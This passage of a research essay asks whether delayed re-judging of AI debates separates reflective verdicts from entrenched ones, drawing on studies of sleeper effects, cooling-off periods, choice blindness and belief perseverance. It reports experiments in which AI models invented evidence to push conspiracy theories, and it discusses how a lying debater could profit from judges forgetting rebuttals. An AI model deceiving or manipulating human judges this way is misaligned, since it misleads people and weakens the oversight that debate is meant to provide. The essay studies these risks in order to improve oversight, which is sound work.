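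Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions right after the conversation, and no one appears to have published a later measurement of the reduction. Gallegos and colleagues also measured only the immediate effect. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), another experiment on persuasion by AI, lists the lack of a follow-up among its limitations.

A smaller difference between the groups at follow-up wouldn't by itself show that disclosure had stopped protecting people, because ordinary fading also shrinks the difference. Suppose 40% of the shift remained after a month in both groups, which is about what *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found. People who didn't know the chatbot's aim would be 5.0 points closer to its position than before the conversation, and people who knew it would be 2.5 points closer. The difference would have fallen from 6.3 points to 2.5, but disclosure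 would still have halved the chatbot's influence. If both groups were 5.0 points closer, the protection from disclosure would be gone. That would be only a relative sleeper effect, because neither group would have moved further towards the chatbot's position after the conversation.

The timing of a disclosure could matter too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the disclosure before the conversation and saw a reminder throughout, so they could be wary from the first message. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, naming an AI author at the top of a story didn't significantly change how credible people found it, but revealing hidden AI use later made it less credible. Late revelations have produced sleeper effects elsewhere. The news experiment measured credibility rather than persuasion, so we can't tell from it whether the story's influence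 would recover.

Debate judges already know most of what the fullest disclosure provided, namely that both speakers are AIs and that each is trying to win. If this knowledge makes them more sceptical, it should do so for both sides, so its fading would not obviously favour either. But a rebuttal casts doubt on only one side's argument.

### A rebuttal as a discounting cue

No one appears to have tested for a sleeper effect in AI debates, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose that, in the debate about banning cars from a city centre, the side against the ban says that shops in a nearby town lost a third of their trade after a similar ban. The other side replies that roadworks had closed the main street during the same months. The judge rightly dismisses the point and votes for the ban. When asked again a month later, the judge remembers that the shops lost a third of their trade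 but has forgotten the roadworks, and votes against the ban.

Sleeper effects have appeared under conditions much like those of a debate. The rebuttal comes after the claim, the claim sounds strong by itself, and the judge is paying attention and has a decision to make. Pratkanis and colleagues count a counterargument as a discounting cue. They also compare their results with a 1959 experiment in which Miller and Campbell gave people two opposing messages in close succession. The second message had more influence at first, but the first had more influence later. If debates behave similarly, the order of the speeches could still matter after the judge has forgotten it.

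Giving a verdict wouldn't fully protect the judge from a later change of mind. In many of these experiments, participants also stated an opinion right after the message, and some later moved away from it. Choosing a winner may be a stronger commitment than marking a scale, but none of these experiments compared the two.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker sleeper effect in debates. The editor's note in the four-day-week experiment stated that the article was wrong without addressing its arguments. In a good rebuttal, a debater explains what is wrong with a particular claim, so remembering the claim may also remind the judge of the rebuttal. According to Pratkanis and colleagues, the sleeper effect depends on people failing to connect the two. Judges who write a justification, as Rahman and colleagues' judges did, have to make that connection themselves. Both debaters also face rebuttals,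 so the effects of forgetting them may partly cancel out.

The effects of forgetting won't cancel out if one side depends more on rebuttal than the other. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and a truthful debater may win mostly by exposing what is false in the opponent's case. To win the immediate verdict, that refutation only has to persuade the judge for a few minutes. If judges forget refutations faster than claims, a delayed verdict will be more like a choice between two unanswered speeches, with less influence from the opponent's replies that distinguish debate from consultancy. The delay would most help a liar whose vivid claim was met with a dull, technical refutation.

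On a value question, a reminder could help show whether judges who changed sides had simply forgotten why they had thought the loser was wrong. In a 1953 experiment, Kelman and Hovland reminded some people of the message's distrusted source just before asking for their opinions again. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's figures, agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the reminder and rose by 0.11 without it, though neither change was clearly different from zero.

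Debate researchers could do the same by showing half of the returning judges each side's main rebuttal before they vote again. If these judges mostly kept their original verdicts while the others changed theirs, the likely cause would be that the others had forgotten the rebuttals. The reminder would have to include both sides' rebuttals, at similar length, because showing only one would be a new attempt to persuade the judges.

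## Do people decide better after a cooling-off period?

People sometimes decide better after a cooling-off period, but the evidence is weaker than the popularity of these periods suggests. A cooling-off period is a wait between hearing a case and giving, or confirming, a decision. It is meant to improve the decision, which doesn't become final until the wait is over. Delayed re-judging compares an earlier answer with a later one without assuming that the later one is better. An AI developer that trained debaters only on verdicts given a week after the debate would be imposing a cooling-off period. That makes sense only if people judge better after a week, or are at least harder to manipulate.

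### The right to cancel a purchase

The most familiar cooling-off periods are in consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires door-to-door sellers to tell buyers that they can cancel a purchase of more than $25 within three business days. Other American laws give a similar right to people who buy gym memberships or dance lessons, or who borrow against their homes. European law allows two weeks to cancel. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern traces the idea to an English law of 1964.

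Lawmakers were worried about high-pressure selling in people's homes, where a customer can't leave as easily as in a shop and may feel obliged to be polite to a guest. In theory, the effect of the sales talk would wear off once the seller had gone, and the buyer could then think, compare prices and cancel. Supporters also hoped the rule would change how sellers behaved. Senator Frank Moss told the FTC in 1971 that high-pressure tactics would be pointless if a purchase had to make as much sense after reflection as it did during the pitch. Training AI debaters only on delayed verdicts would rely on the same reasoning.

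Few buyers use their right to cancel a purchase. Sovern had research assistants phone 1,875 American businesses in 2010. Of the 200 that agreed to answer, mostly home improvement contractors, 155 gave their customers written notice of a right to cancel. Among these, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Businesses that volunteer for a survey may treat their customers better than others do, so cancellation could be more common elsewhere.

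An earlier survey for the FTC, published in 1981, questioned more than 1,400 consumers. Hundreds had bought something that the doorstep rule covered, but none reported using the rule to cancel. Most were very satisfied with their purchases. About four fifths of the buyers didn't receive the goods until the three days were over, so they had time to calm down but couldn't learn anything from using what they had bought.

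In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern offered two explanations for why so few buyers cancel. Sellers may be offering better deals because they know buyers can back out, or the right may do no good. In an earlier article, he doubted the first explanation, arguing that cancellations are too rare to frighten a dishonest seller. But cancellations would also be rare if the threat of them kept sellers honest, so the numbers alone don't show which explanation is right.

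Some buyers probably don't know about their right to cancel. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Buyers who do know about the right may still talk themselves into liking what they bought.

The right to cancel could make buyers more careless in their first decision. Nearly a third of the sellers who answered the question thought buyers were more willing to buy because they could cancel, though most disagreed. Sovern also cites research suggesting that people overestimate how likely they are to use such a right. Debate judges who know they will get a second vote might follow the debate less carefully before the first.

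A right to cancel also treats silence as agreement. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, proposed a model law under which a sale made away from the seller's premises would not bind buyers until they confirmed it in writing. Researchers could similarly count a debate verdict only if the judge returns and votes again. Judges could still repeat their first answer without thinking, but researchers wouldn't mistake a failure to reply for a considered opinion.

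### Reconsidering an unfair offer

Economists have tested cooling-off periods with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second player, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders often reject low offers even though this costs them money, and anger seems to be part of the reason. If the anger fades during a wait, more responders should accept.

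Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game in pairs, with €10 to split. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. The other half filled in the questionnaire after seeing the offer and decided about ten minutes later. Responders accepted 75% of €2 offers after the wait, compared with 16% without it. For €1 offers, the figures were 66% and zero.

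What people did while they waited made no detectable difference. Some answered questions about things like their favourite colour, some did puzzles like those in an intelligence test, and others gave their views on social justice. But only about 14 of the delayed responders did each task, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) used a longer wait and a design more like delayed re-judging. Its 1,250 participants played online for 10 points, and the proposer could offer only an even split or 8 for themselves and 2 for the responder. Responders learned only after answering that they could answer again 24 hours later. Each point was worth €1 in cash in one version and a ticket in a lottery with six €500 prizes in the other. A ticket was also worth €1 on average, but the researchers expected the large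 prizes to make the stakes feel higher.

These are the results for responders who received the 8:2 offer:

| Payment | Responders | Rejected at once | Rejected a day later | Switched to accepting | Switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 94 | 40 (43%) | 37 (39%) | 9 | 6 |
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 31 (28%) | 23 (21%) | 11 | 3 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high, but the evidence for this is thin. The fall in rejections among lottery players was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Of those who first rejected the offer, 35% of the lottery players later accepted it, compared with 23% of the cash players, a difference that chance could easily produce.

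The cash results look much like test-retest noise. Fifteen people changed their answers, but the number of rejections fell by only three. The experiment also had no group that answered again immediately, so it can't separate the effect of waiting a day from that of being asked twice.

The ten-minute delay had a much larger effect than the delay of a whole day, possibly because the students in Maastricht waited before giving any answer, whereas the online players had to reverse a decision they had already made. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to reverse a decision, in which case their experiment understates the effect of cooling off. If that's right, a debate judge should wait before giving a first verdict rather than reconsider one given immediately.

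However, the two experiments also had very different acceptance rates without a delay. Only 16% of the students accepted €2 out of €10, while 57% of the online cash players accepted the same split. Grimm and Mengel had only 42 responders in each group, and fewer still received a low offer, so part of the large effect they found may come from an unusually low acceptance rate in the group that didn't wait.

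Accepting also isn't obviously the better decision. It earns the responder more money, but someone might think carefully and still prefer to punish an unfair proposer. Grimm and Mengel ask which of the two decisions reflects what people really want, but they can't tell from their experiment. They calculate that a proposer could earn the most by offering €5 to people who answered at once but only €1 to people who waited. If everyone calmed down before answering, proposers would have less reason to be fair.

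Value questions raise the same difficulty. A judge who hears that a policy would harm children may be angry for good reason, and the anger may be part of taking the harm seriously. A verdict given a week later isn't better just because the judge has calmed down.

### Jurors who have read the news

A juror's task is closer to a debate judge's, because jurors also hear two opposing sides and then decide. Researchers have found that pretrial publicity, the news coverage jurors see before a trial, makes guilty verdicts more likely when it is hostile to the defendant. Courts sometimes postpone a trial in the hope that the coverage's influence will fade.

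In *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making* (2008), Ruva and McEvoy tested a delay between the evidence and the verdict, which is where a cooling-off period for debate judges would fall. Mock jurors read articles that were hostile to a defendant, favourable to the defendant, or about something else. Five days later they watched a video of a murder trial. Half gave their verdicts immediately and half two days later.

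The articles influenced the verdicts, and the two-day wait had no detectable effect on how guilty jurors thought the defendant was. But jurors who waited made more mistakes about whether a piece of information had come from the trial or from the news. A debate judge who made the same mistake might remember a debater's unsupported claim as something from a newspaper, and so trust it more.

Two days may be too short for a bias to fade, and it can last much longer. *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 2014) used the real New York trial of police officers charged over the shooting of Sean Bell. In Boston, where few people knew about the case, 156 mock jurors read newspaper articles that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. Two weeks later they began following the trial in six online sessions over ten weeks. At the end, 63% of the jurors who had read pro-prosecution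 articles found the defendants guilty on at least one count, compared with 40% of those who had read pro-defence articles.

The bias therefore lasted about three months, despite evidence from both sides and instructions to ignore the news. The researchers suggest that jurors interpreted the later evidence in light of the articles. If so, waiting after the trial wouldn't help much, because the bias would already be part of how jurors understood the case.

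A group of 115 New Yorkers showed a similar gap, 72% against 41%, based on coverage they had seen on their own. Because the shooting happened 14 months before the trial, Daftary-Kapur and Penrod doubt that postponing trials protects defendants. But the New Yorkers chose their own news and could have kept reading about the case until the trial began. The Boston result is better evidence that the influence of publicity lasts, though it doesn't show how much that influence had faded, because no group gave a verdict soon after reading the articles.

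Experiments that did vary the delay had mixed results. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod describe one from 1986 in which publicity had the same influence whether people saw it immediately before the trial or a week earlier. In another, by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll in 1990, the influence of factual publicity weakened with time while that of emotional publicity seemed to persist. This second result is the opposite of what cooling-off laws assume, and it also fits poorly with the prediction behind delayed re-judging.

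The communication researcher Jon Bruschke thinks the effect of pretrial publicity is massively overstated, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. Experiments that present more of the trial evidence have produced mixed results. A strong case may outweigh whatever jurors read beforehand, in which case postponing the trial would make little difference.

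### What changes during the wait

Anger can outlast a cooling-off period. When the online players made their final decisions a day later, those with an unfair offer still reported more anger than those with an even split. Nine of the 11 lottery players who switched to accepting gave a reason along the lines of "two lottery tickets are better than none". They may still have resented the offer but had time to consider what they would lose by rejecting it.

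The ultimatum game is unusually well suited to a cooling-off period because players have almost nothing to remember. The problem fits in a sentence, and the final screen showed the offer again. A debate judge has much more to remember, so during a wait the judge can forget good reasons as bad influences fade.

Suppose 100 judges hear a debate on a checkable question and 65 vote for the right answer. Ten of the 35 who are wrong were swayed only by a debater's confident tone. If that influence wears off during a week's wait and nothing else changes, 75 judges will be right. But if 15 of the original 65 also forget the rebuttal that convinced them and go back to a wrong first guess, only 60 will be right, five fewer than before the wait, even though the tone's influence has faded.

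A wait also lets in outside information. For buyers, it is partly meant to, since comparing prices can reveal a bad deal. The players in the online game had little time to look for outside information, and only one of those who changed their minds had talked to anyone about the game. A judge given a week could check a debater's statistics, but could also talk to friends with strong opinions. Discussion can spread bias as well as correct it. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, a summary of research on juries, reports that jurors exposed to pretrial publicity can pass its influence on to other jurors during deliberation.

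No debate experiment appears to have tested whether a cooling-off period makes judges more accurate. The detective debates of Liu and colleagues would suit such a test, since each mystery has a known culprit. One group of judges could vote at once, a second could wait a day before voting for the first time, and a third could wait a day and then see the original evidence again, without the speeches, before voting. If the second group did worse than the first and the third did better than the first, waiting would help only when judges didn't have to rely on memory.

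## Does a stable verdict show reflection or entrenchment?

A stable verdict doesn't show either by itself, because a reflective judge and an entrenched one can both give the same answer twice. A reflective judge has weighed the reasons and remains ready to change the verdict for better ones. An entrenched judge keeps it because of a commitment, a group identity or the memory of an earlier answer, and responds little to reasons.

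The debate about banning cars from a city centre gives an example of each combination of grounds and durability:

| | Verdict lasts | Verdict fades |
|---|---|---|
| **Good grounds** | The judge votes for the ban because its air-quality figures stood up to rebuttal. A month later the judge votes for it again, but would reconsider if the figures proved wrong. | The judge votes for the ban after following a careful explanation of why traffic wouldn't simply move to nearby streets. A month later the judge has forgotten the explanation and returns to a first guess. |
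| **Bad grounds** | The judge votes for the ban because its debater sounded sure, then defends the vote to friends and repeats it a month later. | The judge votes for the ban because its debater sounded sure. A month later the impression has gone, and the judge votes against it. |

A stable verdict isn't proof of reflection, because a judge may stick to a bad vote after defending it to friends. Judges may also change a well-grounded verdict because they have forgotten the good explanation behind it. How much a second vote reveals depends on how common these two cases are.

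Suppose 60 of 100 verdicts have good grounds. If 70% of those last, and 50% of the badly grounded ones do, then 42 good verdicts and 20 bad ones survive the month. Good grounds now lie behind 68% of the surviving verdicts, up from 60% of the original ones. The 38 verdicts that faded include 18 good ones. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{lasted})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{lasted})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{lasted}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{lasted}\mid\text{bad})}$$

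The last fraction is 1.4 in this example. If entrenchment raised the survival rate of bad verdicts to 70%, the fraction would be 1, and we could learn nothing about a verdict's grounds from its stability. If it raised the rate to 80%, a lasting verdict would be slightly more likely than a new one to have bad grounds. No one appears to have measured this fraction for AI debates.

### Considered judgments

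One reason to expect a fraction above 1 is the theory that effortful thinking makes opinions last, although the evidence for it is thin. Another comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave a special role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to "considered judgments", which people make in conditions that favour sound judgment. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Moral theory then looks for principles that fit the remaining judgments, and people adjust the principles and judgments until they reach a fit between them, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

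In his 1951 article "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", Rawls required a considered judgment to be stable, meaning that competent judges reach the same judgment on similar cases at other times and places. But his description of considered judgments in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) doesn't list stability.

The later version seems a better guide to debate verdicts. Fear and haste come and go, so a judgment made without them will probably be the same next month. Stability is therefore usually a sign that a judgment was made under good conditions, but it isn't itself one of those conditions. A judge who owns a car park in the city centre will still have a financial interest in the verdict next month, so voting against the ban again wouldn't make that vote a considered judgment. Rawls also expected people to revise some of their considered judgments, so he didn't mean verdicts that no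 argument could change.

Delayed re-judging cannot meet even the 1951 requirement, which is for agreement among many competent judges across similar cases. A matching second vote shows only that one person gave the same answer to the same question twice.

### Choosing a side

A verdict is a choice, and choosing something may make people like it more. In a 1956 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm had 225 students rate eight products. Each student then chose one of two products as payment and rated the products again. Students tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. A judge who has voted for the car ban might likewise play down the arguments against it.

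Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that results like Brehm's would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because a choice also reveals preferences that a rough first rating missed. For about fifty years, psychologists had treated such results as evidence that choices change preferences.

Suppose 75 of 100 people prefer print A to print B by four places, and the other 25 prefer B by four places. At first, all 100 inaccurately rank A two places above B. Each person then chooses the print they really prefer and ranks the prints again, this time accurately. The chosen print goes from two places ahead to four ahead for the 75, and from two places behind to four ahead for the 25. On average, the chosen print gains three places on the rejected one, although nobody's preference has changed.

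Chen and Risen tested this by having 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Each student chose between the prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. Among those who chose before the second ranking, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. Among the others, the print they would later choose gained 1.75 places, which the choice can't have caused because they hadn't made it yet.

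The difference of 0.45 places wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was small. Its results imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 1.8 places, so choosing could still have had a substantial effect of its own.

The mathematical argument also has a gap. If the first ranking exaggerated most people's preferences, the chosen print's lead could shrink on average. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although a version of it can be recovered. They also point out that the pattern appears in experiments where people choose blind, so their choices can't reveal a preference.

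The main reply was to redesign the experiment to remove the problem. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that did this, with 2,191 participants in total. Choosing still changed preferences by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that unpublished failures explained the result. However, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk, found no effect of choosing alone.

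Choosing probably changes preferences, at least for some kinds of choice, and the change can last. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues had 39 students rate 80 holiday destinations and choose between pairs of them. The change in preference was still there up to three years later. Researchers usually offer people two options they like about equally, so choosing may entrench a verdict most in close debates, where the judge could almost as easily have first voted the other way.

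Chen and Risen's objection also applies to delayed re-judging. If judges who voted for the ban rate it more highly a month later than they did before the debate, voting may have strengthened their opinion. Or the judges who voted for the ban may have been the ones who leaned towards it all along.

### Defending an answer one never gave

A researcher can separate the effect of believing one has given an answer from the reasons for giving it by changing the answer without the person knowing. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) did this in two experiments with 372 people at a Swedish university, reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then went over four of the answers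 with them. The software had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale.

Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They accepted the rest as their own. This failure to notice is known as choice blindness. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week. The table shows how many ratings were then on the opposite side from the person's real first answer, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it:

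| First answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and accepted by the participant | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
| Altered, but corrected by the participant | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| Not altered | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

More than 40% of the accepted answers were still on the wrong side after a week, although nobody had argued for the change.

People more often accepted alterations to answers they had been unsure about, and some of those answers might have changed anyway. Counting all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, avoids this problem. On a 100-point scale, altered answers moved towards the false position by 12.8 points more than unaltered answers in the first experiment and 12.1 points more in the second. A week later the differences were 4.6 and 7.3 points, or 36% and 60% of the initial effect. Some AI conversations full of evidence have retained no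 more of their initial effect.

Strandberg and colleagues had half of the participants explain their answers, some of which had been altered, while the others only read them out and confirmed them. When people accepted an altered answer, those who explained it moved about 10 points further towards the false position than those who only confirmed it. Inventing reasons may have strengthened the change, as the researchers conclude, but people who had to explain also noticed more of the alterations, so the accepted answers in the two groups came from different sorts of people. Across all altered answers, explaining made no statistically significant difference. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also did not change their minds detectably more.

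If explaining an opinion strengthens it regardless of where it came from, writing a justification could help a debate judge remember a good rebuttal, but it could also lead the judge to come up with reasons for a vote that was really based on a debater's tone. The judge might later find those reasons convincing.

The same trick can fool people who evaluate AI answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. In 200 cases, the page asking for a justification showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant, after choosing between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

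The page showed only one answer, so people had to remember the text to notice the swap. Some people who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they remembered something. Wu didn't ask for the choices again later, so only the Swedish experiments show that a false answer can last.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

A judge may also keep a verdict after learning that the evidence for it was false. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford students case studies of a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter preferred taking risks, and the other half read that he preferred caution. The researchers later told most of the students that they had invented the cases and didn't know how risk-taking and success were really related.

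Everyone then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on a test. The figures below, from the second experiment, are the estimate for successful firefighters minus the one for unsuccessful firefighters, in percentage points:

| What students learned and did | Cases favoured risk-taking | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't learn that the cases were invented | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
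| Explained the pattern, then learned that the cases were invented | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Learned that the cases were invented, without first explaining the pattern | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Nearly half of the gap remained after the admission, and two thirds remained if students had first explained the pattern. Each figure is an average of only ten students. The extra effect of explaining wasn't significant on this measure alone, but it was when Anderson and colleagues combined the measure with two similar ones.

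Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason. In interviews afterwards, the students could accurately describe what the researchers had told them, but they still thought the relationship was real. One student who had seen the cases favouring risk-taking warned the researchers that the experiment would fail, because nobody could be convinced of the opposite.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked out an explanation, such as that firefighters need to take risks to save people, still finds it plausible without the two cases. The researchers add that keeping the belief isn't always unreasonable, because even a fictional case can lead someone to notice a real consideration. But the two groups of students held opposite beliefs with similar ease, and they couldn't both be right.

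The same thing might happen in a debate with an invented statistic. Suppose a judge is told that car bans raised trade in five towns, and decides the reason is that people on foot stop at more shops. Even after finding out that the towns don't exist, the judge may still believe the explanation and keep the verdict. But the students gave their estimates in the same session, so this experiment doesn't show how long such a belief lasts.

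### Remembered answers and familiar company

The simplest way for a judge to repeat a verdict is to remember it. Suppose 80% of judges give the same verdict after a month. That could happen if they all thought about the question again and each had an 80% chance of reaching the same answer. It could also happen if 60% repeated their answer from memory and the rest guessed at random between two possible verdicts, since half of those guesses would match the first verdict by chance.

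The Swedish experiments suggest that an answer people think they remember can influence them even when they have no reasons for it. But relying on memory isn't always entrenchment. A judge who weighed the arguments carefully may sensibly trust the verdict after forgetting the details. That trust becomes entrenchment if the judge refuses to recheck the verdict when someone points out a mistake.

A judge's friends, party or profession can also hold a verdict in place. Strandberg and colleagues cite a large study that found people's party affiliation unchanged over almost four decades. Someone whose friends all cycle to work will hear the case for a car ban repeatedly during the month, so a stable vote for it may mostly reflect the group's stable views. If the debate had persuaded this person to oppose the ban, the same friends might persuade them to support it again, and the verdict would seem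 to have faded.

The evidence for this pull is mixed. Partisan leanings returned after Grady and colleagues' warnings about false headlines, but the effects of the libertarian op-eds faded similarly in both parties. Where the pull exists, verdicts that agree with the judge's group look more considered than verdicts that go against it, whatever the quality of the arguments.

### Durability and truth

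False beliefs can last, as popular psychology myths do, but the effects of true arguments may still last longer on average than those of false ones. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to hear true or false arguments and following both groups for weeks, which no experiment described here has done.

The closest comparison covers only a single session. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

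Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for it, and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be chance. But more people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory (16%) than when it argued for it (7%).

Results varied among other models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was told to convince.

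Truth had an advantage when the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The AI then raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points when told to argue for it and lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against it. The advantage came partly from the AI, which sometimes argued against the theory when it had to stick to the facts. Listeners provided less protection against false claims, since they rated the case for the theory as stronger and more informative than the case against it when the AI was free to invent evidence. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rarely noticed inaccurate claims.

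After an AI argued for a theory, participants learned that the AI had probably misled them. They then talked with a second AI, which rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, both groups had the second conversation. It again reversed the effect of the false claims, but not the effect of the case against the theory.

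People gave up the new beliefs when they heard good reasons to, which suggests that the beliefs weren't yet entrenched. But the correction came within minutes. The participants had been unsure from the start, and they hadn't had time to defend the theory to friends or build other opinions on it. Nobody knows whether the correction would have worked as well a month later.

The fall below the starting point also needs explaining, because withdrawing false evidence should only have returned people to where they began. The second AI may have given them good new evidence against the theory. They may have reacted against the theory because they had just learned of the deception, or they may have followed whichever AI spoke last. This final explanation fits poorly with the fourth experiment, where the second conversation preserved the effect of the true case.

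The firefighter students kept much of their belief after a correction, while these participants kept none of theirs, possibly because Anderson and colleagues only withdrew the evidence. The second AI also offered another explanation, for example that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. A debater's rebuttal may therefore do more to stop a bad verdict from becoming entrenched if it offers another explanation than if it only discredits the evidence.

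Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed conspiracy believers for two months and found that accurate persuasion can last. Researchers don't have a matching result for false persuasion, because it would be unethical to leave people misled for that long. In Sheen's kidney experiment, the quality of the reasoning didn't clearly predict how long its effect lasted, and only stories still had a clear effect of their own after seven weeks. A lasting verdict could be a sign of truth, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that it is.

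### Whether arguments make people more certain

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment that tested whether conversations with AI make people more certain of what they already think, as one might expect if the conversations entrenched them. GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people. It tried to strengthen each person's stated view on an issue such as housing, immigration or the economy, tried to weaken it, or talked about something non-political. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and the experiment found no evidence that the AI could make them more confident.

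*AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, by Sevi and Mekik, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports an average loss of about 4 percentage points, with 1,293 people taking part in both rounds. If the experiments are the same, about a third of the participants didn't return, and the lasting effect depends partly on who dropped out.

The result counts against the idea that people's opinions harden quickly when they hear an AI argue for their own side. It's less informative about debates, where a judge forms a new verdict after hearing both sides. People who are already confident also have little room to become more confident.

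Confidence is different from entrenchment, since a judge who is 95% sure of a verdict may drop it after one good objection, and one who is 60% sure may keep it for years out of loyalty. Reflection can even lower confidence. When Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) asked conspiracy believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their beliefs, the believers' conviction weakened, whether or not they reflected with a chatbot. A debate judge who spends the month thinking about both sides might therefore return with the same verdict but less confidence in it.

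## Which further tests can tell reflection from entrenchment?

Researchers could distinguish reflection from entrenchment by varying what judges do before they vote again. For example, reading a strong new argument should change some reflective judges' minds but have little effect on entrenched ones. A single study could combine several such tests. This proposal combines methods that researchers have used separately, and nobody appears to have tried it on AI debates.

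In the basic version, each judge reads one debate, votes, and votes again a month later. One side has slanted speeches, like those in the detective debates, so the researchers can measure how much of the rhetoric's influence remains. The table shows five additions and the results to expect from each kind of judge:

| Addition | If judges are reflective | If judges are entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Half the judges don't vote on day one | Their later verdicts look like everyone else's | Judges who voted on day one keep more of the rhetoric's influence |
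| Some judges read a new argument before the later vote | A strong argument moves them and a weak one hardly does | Neither argument moves them much |
| Some judges recall the debate before the later vote | They keep verdicts they can support and reconsider the rest | They keep their verdicts whether or not they can recall good reasons |
| Some judges reread the debate before the later vote | Those who had forgotten a good argument return to the verdict it supported | Rereading makes little difference |
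| Some debates have known answers | Lasting verdicts are right more often than fading ones | Lasting verdicts are right no more often |

At follow-up, the researchers could randomly assign each judge to one of five groups before the new vote: no preparation, reading a strong new argument, reading a weak one, recalling the debate, or rereading it. The study wouldn't need to test every combination of these tasks.

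### Withholding the first vote

One test would have half the judges skip the day-one vote, so that they have no vote to remember or defend. These judges would be told only after reading the debate that they won't vote, so that both halves read it in the same way, and would do a short unrelated task instead. Many will still have privately picked a side, so the comparison isolates the effect of stating a verdict, not of forming one.

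*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same comparison over a few seconds. People watched two patterns of moving dots and estimated their average direction. Between the patterns, they either reported which way the first had moved or just pressed a button. People gave less weight to the second pattern after reporting a direction. The same happened when people averaged two series of numbers.

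If debate judges behave similarly, voting on day one should make them less responsive to anything they learn later. A weak response to a strong new argument, rather than an unusually long-lasting verdict, might be the clearest sign of commitment.

The form of the first vote may matter too. *Belief updating in decision-variable space* reports that more fine-grained choices have a stronger pull on later ones. Asking judges for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 on day one could therefore entrench them more than asking them to pick a side. But without that rating, the researchers couldn't see whether a judge who kept the same verdict had become less sure of it.

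### Strong and weak arguments

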